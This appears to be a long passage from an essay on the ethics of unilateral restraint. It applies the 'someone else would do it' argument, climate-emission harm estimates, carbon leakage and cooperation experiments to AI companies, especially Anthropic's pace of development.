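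The most serious charge concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement against Anthropic. Its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that Anthropic, by concentrating on coding, has advanced this process more aggressively than any other company. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" to investors, in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next. By September, Claude was reportedly making more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions.

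Amodei's reasons for slowing down suggest that this sort of acceleration does a lot of damage. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. This helps excuse any acceleration that Anthropic caused in its early years. But now that models are good enough to study, he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Self-improvement shortens that period, which presumably increases the risk.

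Anthropic can reply that its rivals would have automated their research anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have done without Anthropic, so A is very hard to measure and P is just as uncertain. A company that gives a confident figure for the harm its replacement would do, but treats acceleration as too speculative to count, biases the comparison in its own favour.

### Everyone can be the careful one

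Two companies can each sincerely believe the other is more reckless, and both will then continue, although at least one is wrong. Amodei left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and approach to safety, and helped found Anthropic, which gave OpenAI another competitor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

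The replacement argument can lead a group into disaster even if nobody in it makes a mistake. Suppose five companies each add 5 points of risk, for a total of 25. If any one of them left, the other four would expand and add 8 more points between them, for a total of 28. Each company is right to think that leaving on its own would increase the total risk, yet if all five stopped, there would be none. So the argument shows at most that a company shouldn't stop on its own. It doesn't justify opposing a rule that would stop everyone, and it gives the company a strong reason to work for one.

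The argument also becomes more dangerous as more people hear it. Glover considers a similar worry about his own view, that it might have terrible results if everyone accepted it, because most people don't reason very subtly and tend to favour themselves. He answers that a person can consistently follow a morality that tells them to keep parts of it secret. A company can't keep the replacement argument secret, because it has to justify its work to employees, officials and the public, and its competitors can read the justification too. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira complained that when people as worried as Anthropic's staff build AI, they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. His opponent, Rob Miles, said that Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem,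 but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

### A judge with a financial interest

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Two months earlier, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected that the man proposing to pace the industry ran a company that was both winning the race and advertising a $30 trillion market. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a more cynical view from analysts and former government evaluators, who thought both companies were using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight before going public.

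A financial interest doesn't make the replacement argument false, but it matters because the argument depends on estimates that nobody can check, and a small error in them can change the conclusion. In the example with the table, if the true risk from a replacement were 1 point instead of 3, continuing would have no advantage even without any acceleration. An honest executive could easily make a mistake of that size, and a company with a lot of money at stake is more likely to overestimate the replacement's risk than to underestimate it.

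In Anthropic's defence, Amodei cites decisions that lost the company money or time. Mowshowitz lists several of them, including a delay to a model called Mythos, strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He accepts that these were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, though the Center for AI Safety argues that the resulting donations could make safety organisations even more reluctant to criticise the company.

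Caution can also be good for business. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when it announced its six-week training delay in November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading proves little, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that investors will always abandon a company that slows down.

A better safeguard is to let somebody else judge. If marginal risk analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body. It also has rules for choosing outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. However, it has to use them only if a risk report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, or if the trust asks for a review. Because the argument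 is so easy to misuse, companies should have to get outside review whenever they rely on it.

### Where would the company stop?

R, the risk from everyone else's work, is in both totals, so it cancels out when they are compared. A company could therefore use the replacement argument when R was 2 percent and again when it was 50 percent, as long as someone less careful was always ready to take over. Each step might be better than handing the lead to that rival, but the steps together could still end in catastrophe.

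Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may end this delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the danger is likely to be greatest. In its policy, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

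Karnofsky believes that pausing alone could become a good idea, and has written a private document about when it would be. He opposes committing to this because the right decision would depend on things like the political climate and who would find the evidence convincing, and he doubts anyone can specify these in advance. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

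Amodei's condition fits the replacement argument. If care made no difference, the company's own work would be as dangerous as its replacement's (O = P) and its safety research would achieve nothing (S = 0), so any acceleration would make stopping better. The argument therefore has a stopping point, but a company could reach it late because it might keep believing that its next safety technique would work.

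Other evidence should lead the company to stop sooner. Continuing would lose most of its justification if competitors were about as careful as the company, couldn't make use of the customers and staff it gave up, or copied its advances in capability while ignoring its safety research. Repeated failures to control its own models would show that O was higher than it had thought. Karnofsky may be right that a rigid promise to pause would be a mistake, but a company can say in advance what evidence would change its mind without promising to pause. Outsiders could then at least see whether it kept revising those criteria as the results came in.

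### Doing what someone else would do anyway

Most people think a gas-chamber attendant must refuse even if someone crueller will take the job. Glover traces one explanation to Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. On this principle, a person's own actions matter as well as the outcome.

Glover objects that such a person keeps his own hands clean at other people's expense. He discusses another of Williams's cases, in which a traveller, Jim, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one captive, the soldiers will free the other nineteen. Williams claims only that it isn't obvious that Jim should shoot. Glover would forgive a man who couldn't bring himself to fire, but not one who let nineteen people die to preserve his integrity. He compares the second man to an old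 woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

Glover's reply is convincing for Jim, who knows that nineteen people will live if he accepts and gains nothing by accepting. An AI company, by contrast, can't identify anyone it will save, has to guess what its rivals would do, and makes money from the work. The more a company's case resembles Jim's, with strong evidence of a large reduction in danger and little profit, the harder it is to insist that the company must not do the work itself. If it can show only that someone else might do slightly worse, its excuse is closer to the hired killer's.

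## Is refraining a way of helping others or of not endangering them?

Murphy's compliance condition limits how much people must do to help others, but it doesn't limit rules against harming. It applies only to principles that give everyone the same aim, such as keeping as many people alive as possible. A rule against poisoning wells gives each person the separate aim of not poisoning one herself. If nine neighbours poison the village well, this rule doesn't require the tenth to make up for what they did, but it still forbids her to add more poison.

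Other people's wrongdoing can make such a rule harder to keep. Suppose so many drivers are drunk that walking home is dangerous. A man who has had six beers might be safer driving, and if he walks, he is worse off than he would be if everyone else were sober. But he still may not drive, because he would endanger other people. Likewise, once six actors in the ten-actor prisoner's dilemma have gone ahead, Murphy's limit means that a seventh may go ahead too if holding back would only help the others, but not if going ahead would harm them.

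There are exceptions when refraining would be ruinous. In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson imagines a stampede that is killing people. Each runner holds a button, and the stampede will stop peacefully once more than half of them press it, but anyone who stops running before then will be trampled to death. Budolfson concludes that each runner must press the button but may keep running. This is close to Hobbes's excuse, but few drivers or companies would be ruined by refraining.

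### Does a Sunday drive harm anybody?

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers driving a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He surveys a range of moral principles and finds none that obliges individuals to cut their emissions. He thinks the drive harms nobody, because climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home. But he allows that it would be morally better not to waste fuel, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed.

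Voiron and Puumala, in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, distinguish three reasons for thinking that one person's emissions make no difference. The emissions may be too small to matter, the harm may happen without them, or their effects may be impossible to foresee. Smallness alone is a poor reason because, as *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) points out, small effects are still effects, and what looks small beside a huge problem may matter a great deal to one person.

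A better test is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, argues that a person's emissions may or may not do harm, but certainly do expected harm. Hiller, in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, tries to measure it, starting from the philosopher John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. This works out to 0.43 hours of serious harm per kilogram of carbon dioxide. A 25-mile Sunday drive emits about 14 kilograms, so it does about six hours of expected harm, roughly equivalent to ruining somebody's afternoon.

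Hiller compares the driver to someone who invites a friend out for the afternoon and then leaves her stranded while he enjoys the drive. The fact that other people were stranding their friends too would not excuse him. Hiller also describes the harm as a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining a person's life, which he thinks is too great a risk to take for a trivial pleasure.

Nolt reached his figure by holding each American responsible for one two-billionth of the harm to two billion people over a thousand years. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, denies that this is as bad as being responsible for the suffering or death of one person. The method is also open to question, since a person's share of a total need not equal the amount she adds to it. Hiller accepts this, but thinks the average is a reasonable estimate of what she adds when nobody knows how much damage a given amount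 of warming will do.

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) avoids that problem by estimating the effect of adding one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It combines a model of the economy and the climate with studies of how temperature affects death rates. In its central estimate, every 4,434 tonnes added in 2020 causes one extra death by 2100. An average American's lifetime emissions, 1,276 tonnes, would cause 0.29 deaths if all added that year.

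At this rate, the Sunday drive has about a 1 in 314,000 chance of causing a death, assuming it causes at most one. If the commuter's car emits two tonnes a year, driving it causes on average 1/2,200 of a death each year and about 1/55 over forty years.

These figures are uncertain. Bressler's central estimate assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, and it falls by about half if emissions cuts keep warming to 2.4°C. At the low end of his range, an extra tonne prevents deaths, presumably because fewer people die of cold. At the high end, it causes three times as many deaths as in the central estimate. He counts only temperature-related deaths until 2100. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, also considers hunger, disease and violence, and arrives at an order-of-magnitude estimate of one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

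Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. Given all these estimates, it is hard to maintain that the expected harm is zero, though for a single drive it is very small.

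### A small chance of triggering a large harm

Even if drives do a little damage on average, most may do none while a few do a lot. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a factory with a chimney so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of its poison. Thousands of such factories together make many people ill, but one molecule harms no one, so each owner can apparently say that his own factory makes no difference.

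Kagan rejects this excuse. He argues, as *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change* (Galvin and Harris, 2014) explains, that at some point one more act must trigger the harm. Nobody knows which act that will be, so everyone who performs such an act risks triggering it. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide causes a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The commuter's two tonnes then have a 1 in 2.2 million chance of causing a disaster. Multiplying that chance by 1,000 deaths again gives an expected harm of 1/2,200 of a death.

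Galvin and Harris object that a drive also has tiny chances of doing great good. For example, the driver might come across an accident and save a child who grows up to invent a clean source of energy. But she might also save someone if she took the bus, and there is no reason to expect such chances to favour driving. The climate damage isn't balanced in this way, because extra carbon dioxide makes warming worse on average. They also object that theories based on consequences can't explain why the drive was wrong if nothing bad happens. That may be a problem for such theories, but most people already think a drunk driver acts wrongly even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

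Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that Broome's reasoning would forbid people to breathe more than they need to, because breathing also releases carbon dioxide. This objection seems mistaken. The carbon we exhale comes from plants that recently took it from the air, so breathing adds almost nothing overall, whereas burning petrol adds carbon that would otherwise have stayed underground.

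Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* reports a better objection, from Budolfson. Even if a drive pushes emissions over a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so almost immediately anyway. The world emits as much as the Sunday drive in about 16 millionths of a second, based on an old figure of 28 billion tonnes a year that Hiller quotes. The drive seems to bring the disaster forward by only that much.

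Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny change in timing can alter where a storm forms and whom it kills. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to save lives as to take them, so the two possibilities cancel out. She thinks a drive could make things worse if emissions peaked just as they crossed a threshold, because then nobody else would have pushed them over it, but she considers this extremely unlikely.

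But the threshold argument needs only a small chance that a driver's emissions cause an extra disaster. The number of disasters depends on the total reached when emissions stop adding to it. In the example with a disaster every 4.4 million tonnes, suppose this final total is equally likely to fall anywhere between two thresholds. The chance that two extra tonnes carry it past one is still 1 in 2.2 million. Budolfson's objection therefore shows that most of the thresholds a driver helps to cross don't count against her, but it doesn't reduce the expected harm, as long as her restraint lowers the final total.

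### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky thinks this approach gives the wrong answers even if the numbers are right. In her example, Ms. Lavish drives an SUV to a shop down the street, flies away for weekends, heats an indoor pool and takes a scenic drive most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning, travels mostly on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One of Green's trips could produce the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's. If the expected harm makes Lavish's drive wrong, it makes Green's wrong too. If the expected harm is too small to make either drive wrong, no single trip of Lavish's is wrong. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible.

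She suggests that people have a duty to keep their emissions low enough over time, which leaves them free to choose when to emit. On this view, Green may drive to her hike because she does so rarely. Views that condemn each drive as participation in a harmful system also condemn Green's, so the problem isn't unique to views based on expected harm.

A limit on how much risk a person may impose over time would also distinguish between the two women. Most people accept that others may expose them to slight risks for ordinary purposes, such as driving to see friends, but not that anyone may add to those risks without limit. Driving every Sunday for forty years would cause about 1/150 of a death on average, and Lavish also does many other risky things.

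Nefsky's other proposal is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome is still open and depends partly on how many people act. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) illustrates the limits of this idea with people who use buckets to bail out a sinking ship. They don't help to save it if infallible pumps are about to start anyway. Without the pumps, each bucketful may help even if the ship would have survived with one fewer.

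On this view, someone who gives up a drive can help limit warming as long as the amount of warming is not yet settled. The same reasoning suggests that a driver can help cause harm even if staying at home would have made no victim better off. So whether an act makes a difference may not determine whether it is a way of harming. Joining an assault is wrong even if the victim would suffer just as much without the extra attacker, as Budolfson accepts.

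Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by her own standards. Nefsky criticises expected-harm theories because the reasons they provide may be too weak to outweigh a minor pleasure, or may not exist in every case where we think people should act. Asker thinks helping has the same weakness. Saving a kilogram and saving a tonne could both count as helping, so Nefsky's account certainly makes it hard to tell how much a person should give up to help, whereas expected harm at least provides a scale.

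### How much harm is too much?

Budolfson accepts that individual emissions play a part in causing harm, but denies that this always makes them wrong. In one of his examples, a power plant emits only water vapour, which causes about one snowstorm a year in a poorer country next door. The storm causes fatal road accidents and power cuts there. If you use electricity from the plant, you add a few snowflakes to the storm. Budolfson thinks you clearly don't have to reduce your use of electricity if doing so would be a burden, even if the plant's customers owe the victims compensation.

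The example is convincing partly because the extra snowflakes seem to do nothing. If a household's electricity use had a 1 in 55 chance of killing someone over forty years, as the commuter's driving does on Bressler's central estimate, it would be less obvious that the household could ignore the risk. Budolfson also limits his defence to emissions that a person could avoid only by making a significant sacrifice, and says it doesn't cover wasteful ones, so it does little to justify the Sunday drive.

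The commuter's case is less clear. If a typical victim loses thirty years of life, her two tonnes a year take about 120 hours of life from other people on average. Taking the bus would use 220 hours of her own time, though she could read or sleep during some of them. She may not kill a person to save time, but people generally allow one another to impose very small risks when avoiding them would be burdensome. She can reasonably keep the car if there is no tolerable alternative, but she should give up trips that matter little to her. Budolfson notes that even someone who doesn't have to make burdensome cuts might have to buy offsets if they are cheap enough.

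### A small chance of killing everyone

A single company can have a much larger chance of causing a catastrophe than a driver has. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) describes a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to rise. The driver asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. With four people in the car, the expected toll is 0.04 deaths.

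If an AI system had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. That is more than 400,000 times the expected number from the commuter's forty years of driving. A company that creates such a risk can't excuse itself by calling its contribution negligible.

Häggström doesn't treat this multiplication as decisive. Decision theorists disagree about how to weigh very small probabilities of enormous losses, such as the minute chance that crossing a street will start a chain of events that ends in a world war. But this doubt has less force as the probability rises. Häggström puts the risk from AI well into double-digit percentages and cites Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25 percent. Even a 10 percent risk, the chance of being shot in one round of Russian roulette with a ten-chambered revolver, is too large to ignore.

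Repetition matters because companies keep releasing new models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, since AI might also save humanity from other dangers. He calls this number his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because if every new model carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them.

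The taxi driver asks his passengers, but Häggström observes that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people they may be endangering. He wants democratic consent rather than a veto for each person, like the one a patient has over an operation, because individual vetoes would stop almost every large project. The voters would have to understand the risk and have a real chance to decide about it. Even then, an election in one country would leave out most of the people exposed.

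Benefits can justify some risks. If one of the passengers were dying and the hospital were across the canal, the family might reasonably agree to the jump. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, and many of the people it endangers would share in that good. But the choice is often between building a system now and building it more safely later. If a system would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would lose one life for every 8,000 people alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance that the system would kill everyone by more than 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01 percentage points.

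### Which answers survive

If refraining is a form of aid, Murphy's limit applies to it, and it has to compete with other ways of helping, which are often more effective. Hiller cites estimates by Peter Singer that a donation of between $200 and $2,000 can save a life. At $2,000 a life, a donation of 90 cents would prevent as much expected death as the commuter's car causes in a year. Even if saving a life costs ten times as much, she would need to give only $9, which is a much better use of her resources than 220 hours on a bus. Campaigning for an agreement could also do more good than taking the bus. On this view, unilateral restraint would be a duty mainly for actors whose example changes what others do, and a company could rely on the replacement argument whenever its estimates were right.

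If refraining is a duty not to endanger people, an actor who wants to go ahead has to justify it. Campaigning is then an additional duty and can't replace restraint. A donation that saves one stranger doesn't entitle the donor to endanger another, though an offset might be acceptable if it cancels the danger itself. A company can no longer use the replacement argument to excuse itself just because its rival is slightly worse. It would be endangering people in order to protect them from somebody else, so it needs strong evidence that they will be much safer.

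Fair shares are still useful on this second view, because nobody can live without imposing some risk. Budolfson quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that when contributions that look harmless add up to a harm, only an established allocation scheme can determine which of them are wrongful. Until such a scheme exists, a fair share of a safe total is a sensible guide to how much a person may emit. Other people's excess gives her no reason to raise that limit. On Bressler's figures, a tonne does about twice as much harm in a world that warms by 4.1°C as in one that warms by 2.4°C, so the more others emit, the stronger her reason to emit less.

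The second view fits a company that runs a real risk of causing a catastrophe, as well as Lavish's Sunday drives. It applies more weakly to the commuter, whose journeys do a little expected harm and would be hard to give up. It doesn't fit the assurance game once somebody has gone ahead, because holding back then neither protects nor helps anyone.

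## Whether one actor's restraint makes others hold back or do more

Skipping a drive prevents harm only if it lowers the world's total emissions, which depends partly on how other people respond. One actor's restraint may lead others to do more of the risky activity. Economists call this an offsetting response, or leakage when the activity is emitting greenhouse gases. Restraint may also lead others to hold back, and then a small sacrifice can achieve a great deal.

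### Why others might do more

Suppose two countries share an atmosphere. The first emits x units a year and the second emits y. Emissions benefit the country that produces them, but each extra unit brings it less than the one before. Both countries suffer from the total, and each extra unit does more damage than the one before. The first country chooses x to maximise

12x − x²/2 − (x + y)²/2

When one country emits x units and a second emits y, one more unit brings the first country a benefit of 12 − x and damage of x + y. It stops where benefit and damage are equal, at x = (12 − y)/2. The second country reasons in the same way, so each emits 4, the total is 8, and each has a net gain of 8.

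Now the first country cuts its emissions to 2 and keeps them there. The second country's best reply is (12 − 2)/2 = 5, so the total falls only to 7, and the second country's increase cancels half of the cut. It emits more out of self-interest, because an extra unit hurts it less when there is less pollution in the air. Its net gain rises to 23, while the first country's falls to −2.5. Their combined net gain rises from 16 to 20.5, but the country that made the cut gets none of the increase. The offset grows with the number of countries. If one of ten such countries made a cut, the other nine would cancel nine-tenths of it.

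This result depends on whether the damage from each act changes with the number of others who go ahead. In the ten-actor prisoner's dilemma it stays the same, so one actor's restraint gives the rest no reason to do more. Johnson made the same assumption about damage from carbon dioxide.

### Cutting before a negotiation

The economist Michael Hoel analysed a more general version of the two-country problem in 1991. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) summarises his finding that a unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and at worst raises them. Total emissions can rise when countries negotiate after the cut. *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann 2004) explains that cutting early weakens the leading country's bargaining position, so the countries may agree on smaller total reductions than if it had waited.

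In the example above, cutting early weakens the first country's bargaining position. If both countries are still emitting 4, they can agree to emit 2.4 each, which maximises their combined gain and gives each 14.4 instead of 8. But once the first country has cut to 2, the second gets 23 without any agreement, so it would refuse this one. Under a standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two countries' gains from agreeing, the first would then emit about 1.1 and the second about 3.6. Their total is slightly below the 4.8 they would otherwise have agreed to, so here the early cut hurts the first country but not the climate, though Hoel argues that it can hurt the climate too.

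The leader's bargaining position weakens only because the other country expects the cut to last even if the talks fail. A cut that the leader could plausibly reverse would weaken that position less, but it would also set a less impressive example. Hoel said he was not asking whether one country's action might inspire others, and he assumed that every country except the leader was selfish.

### How much leaks in practice

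In real economies, leakage works largely through prices and investment. A carbon price makes domestic steel more expensive, so customers buy foreign steel and investors build the next plant abroad. Lower demand for coal and oil in one region also makes them cheaper elsewhere. But firms that face a carbon price may develop cleaner methods that spread to other countries, as Steel and colleagues expect solar panels to, which would make leakage smaller or even negative.

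*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage averaged 27 percent, meaning that a cut of 100 tonnes would raise emissions elsewhere by 27 tonnes and lower the world total by 73. The estimates ranged from −8 to 90 percent, and were nearly 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. In one model, leakage through competition fell from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts.

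Studies of what happened after schemes began have mixed results. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on trade in goods, perhaps because the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits in the early years. But they found that firms moved investment away from regulated regions, and that coal plants just outside the areas covered by two American schemes generated slightly more electricity. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama prefecture, however, regulated companies also cut emissions at sites the schemes didn't cover.

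*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3 percent and the average 14 percent. The average is higher because leakage is much higher in some cases, especially in small open economies and industries such as basic metals.

Leakage therefore usually reduces the benefit of a unilateral cut without eliminating it, though there may be exceptions. One model that Chen and colleagues reviewed estimated leakage from an American electricity scheme at 42 percent, but the model's developers warned that counting extra coal exports and gas production might raise the figure above 100 percent.

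These estimates are for policies, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of one driver. When the commuter stops buying petrol, it becomes very slightly cheaper for everyone else, who will burn some of what she saves. If the average of 27 percent held for her, giving up two tonnes a year would lower the total by about one and a half tonnes. Her restraint would have no effect only in special cases, such as when the activity is already under a fixed cap with tradable permits and somebody else can use any permit she leaves.

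### Cuts that carry information

Brandt finds that selfish countries would follow a leader under conditions where its emissions cut reveals that cutting is cheap. Suppose nobody knows how expensive it is to reduce emissions, but the cost is similar in every country. One country pays for research and learns that the cost is low. It can't prove this by announcing it, because other countries know that it wants them to cut more. But it can make a cut so large that no country facing high costs would find it worthwhile. The others then infer that cutting is cheap for them too, and they cut more out of self-interest.

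Brandt warns that the country most likely to hold back first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it is also the one most likely to have overestimated that response. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the object. An actor who is about to hold back alone in the hope that others will follow should ask why others in the same position, with the same information, have not done so.

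In an assurance game, followers need only see that enough others have stopped, and don't need to learn anything about what they would lose by stopping. For example, ten actors might differ in how many others must stop before they will. The first will stop regardless, the second if one other does, the third if two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine. The first actor's restraint brings in the second, their restraint brings in the third, and eventually all ten stop. But if the second actor also needed two others to stop, nobody would follow the first. A second volunteer would then be enough to get the rest to stop.

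The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example to explain why one crowd riots and another, made up of nearly the same people, goes home. So a would-be leader who knows roughly how cooperative people are may still be unable to predict what will happen.

### People who give if others give

Experimenters have measured cooperation with games in which contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with less. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor ended up with 0.6 tokens less than if they had kept it.

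The students played only once, so nobody could build a reputation. Each filled in a table with how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenters used one member's table in each group to calculate real payments, so careless answers could cost money.

Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Most of the conditional cooperators favoured themselves a little. Only 12 percent of their entries were above what the others would be giving, and only four of these students matched the others exactly.

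Fischbacher and colleagues use this bias to explain why cooperation usually decays when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose three members of a group of four each give 90 percent of the other members' average contribution in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6 in the next round, then 3.6, then about 2.2. Their contributions are soon close to zero, although none of the three has decided to stop cooperating.

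A member who always gives all 20 tokens can stop the decline in contributions. If the other three follow the 90 percent rule, their contributions settle at 15 each. The leader then earns 26 tokens a round, more than the 20 she would earn if nobody gave anything. But if one of the three is a free rider, the other two settle at about 8.6 each and the leader earns only about 15, while the free rider earns about 35. If 30 percent of people are free riders, as in Zurich, a group of three followers chosen at random will include at least one about two-thirds of the time. So an unselfish leader can often help the group, but she may well earn less than if nobody gave anything.

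### Leaders in the laboratory

Sturm and Weimann tested leadership directly, with 120 economics students in Magdeburg. In each of 24 groups, five students played the heads of national delegations and decided how much pollution to cut in each of ten rounds. In half of the groups all five chose at once, while in the other half one chose first and the others saw that choice before making their own.

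In ten of the twelve groups, the leader began by cutting at or near the level that would have been best for all five members. If everyone had been selfish, the leader would have cut less than if no one went first, knowing that the others would then do more, and going first would have made matters worse. In three of the ten groups, the followers went along until the last or second-last round. In the other seven, most of the followers took advantage of the leader, and cooperation failed. On average across all the groups, total cuts were 12 to 20 percent larger with a leader than without one, but with so few groups, this difference could easily be due to chance.

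The leaders earned slightly less than the same countries did in groups without a leader, and each follower earned about 6 to 8 percent more. Sturm and Weimann conclude that countries hoping to profit from leadership "should not put too much hope in the effect of their good example". In an earlier experiment by van der Heijden and Moxnes, the followers did respond significantly to the leader, but again too little to repay her.

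The Magdeburg experiment was a hard test of whether others follow a leader's restraint, because the students had just had an hour's lesson that included how much they could gain by free riding, and the leader could not reward followers or exclude cheats. However, the results may overstate the leader's influence. Followers cut more in groups whose leaders cut more, but a leader who sees others cooperating has a reason to carry on, so the followers may also have influenced the leader.

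### A disaster that everyone wants to avoid

The prospects for cooperation are better if people can avoid a shared loss by reaching a known target. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), each member of a six-person group received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, that they would all lose it.

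When the risk was 90 percent, five of the ten groups reached the target, and the others only just missed it. At 50 percent, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 percent none did.

The level of risk also changes which kind of game the players face. A player who pays her fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain if the others pay theirs. If she pays nothing and the group misses the target, she keeps €4 on average at a 90 percent risk, so she would rather pay if the others will, as in an assurance game. At a 10 percent risk she keeps €36 on average, so she would rather not pay whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 percent, both choices leave her with €20 on average.

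Even in the assurance version, half the groups failed to reach the target, although everyone knew what it was and could see what the others had paid. People facing real dangers usually have less information. If the target could be anywhere between €60 and €180, paying an extra €2 would reduce the chance of disaster only slightly, and a selfish player would be tempted to keep the money.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar experiment in which players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became more willing to keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. This suggests that an actor who wants others to follow should focus more on keeping willing actors from giving up than on persuading unwilling ones.

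### Solar panels and second-hand beliefs

The best evidence from outside the laboratory that people follow an example comes from a campaign to put solar panels on houses in Connecticut. In each town, a volunteer organiser, usually somebody well known locally, encouraged residents to sign up. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, published 2018) compared organisers who had installed panels through the campaign with those who had only recommended them. Across 58 towns with 1.4 million residents, the organisers who had installed panels recruited 62.8 percent more people.

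Those organisers may have recruited more residents because they were keener or had better installers in their towns. To check, the study compared organisers by whether their roofs were suitable for panels. Shade on a roof has little to do with its owner's enthusiasm, but it strongly affects whether the owner installs panels. Organisers who installed panels because their roofs were suitable still recruited more residents, which makes it more likely that their example was responsible.

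The researchers then ran three online experiments with 1,805 people. Participants read about an organiser who either had or had not installed panels, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install them. The average was about 5.1 if he had and 4.0 if he had not. In the second experiment, they also read what he had said in private. He was far more persuasive if he had no panels but privately believed in them (an average of about 4.9) than if he had panels but privately did not believe in them (about 2.5).

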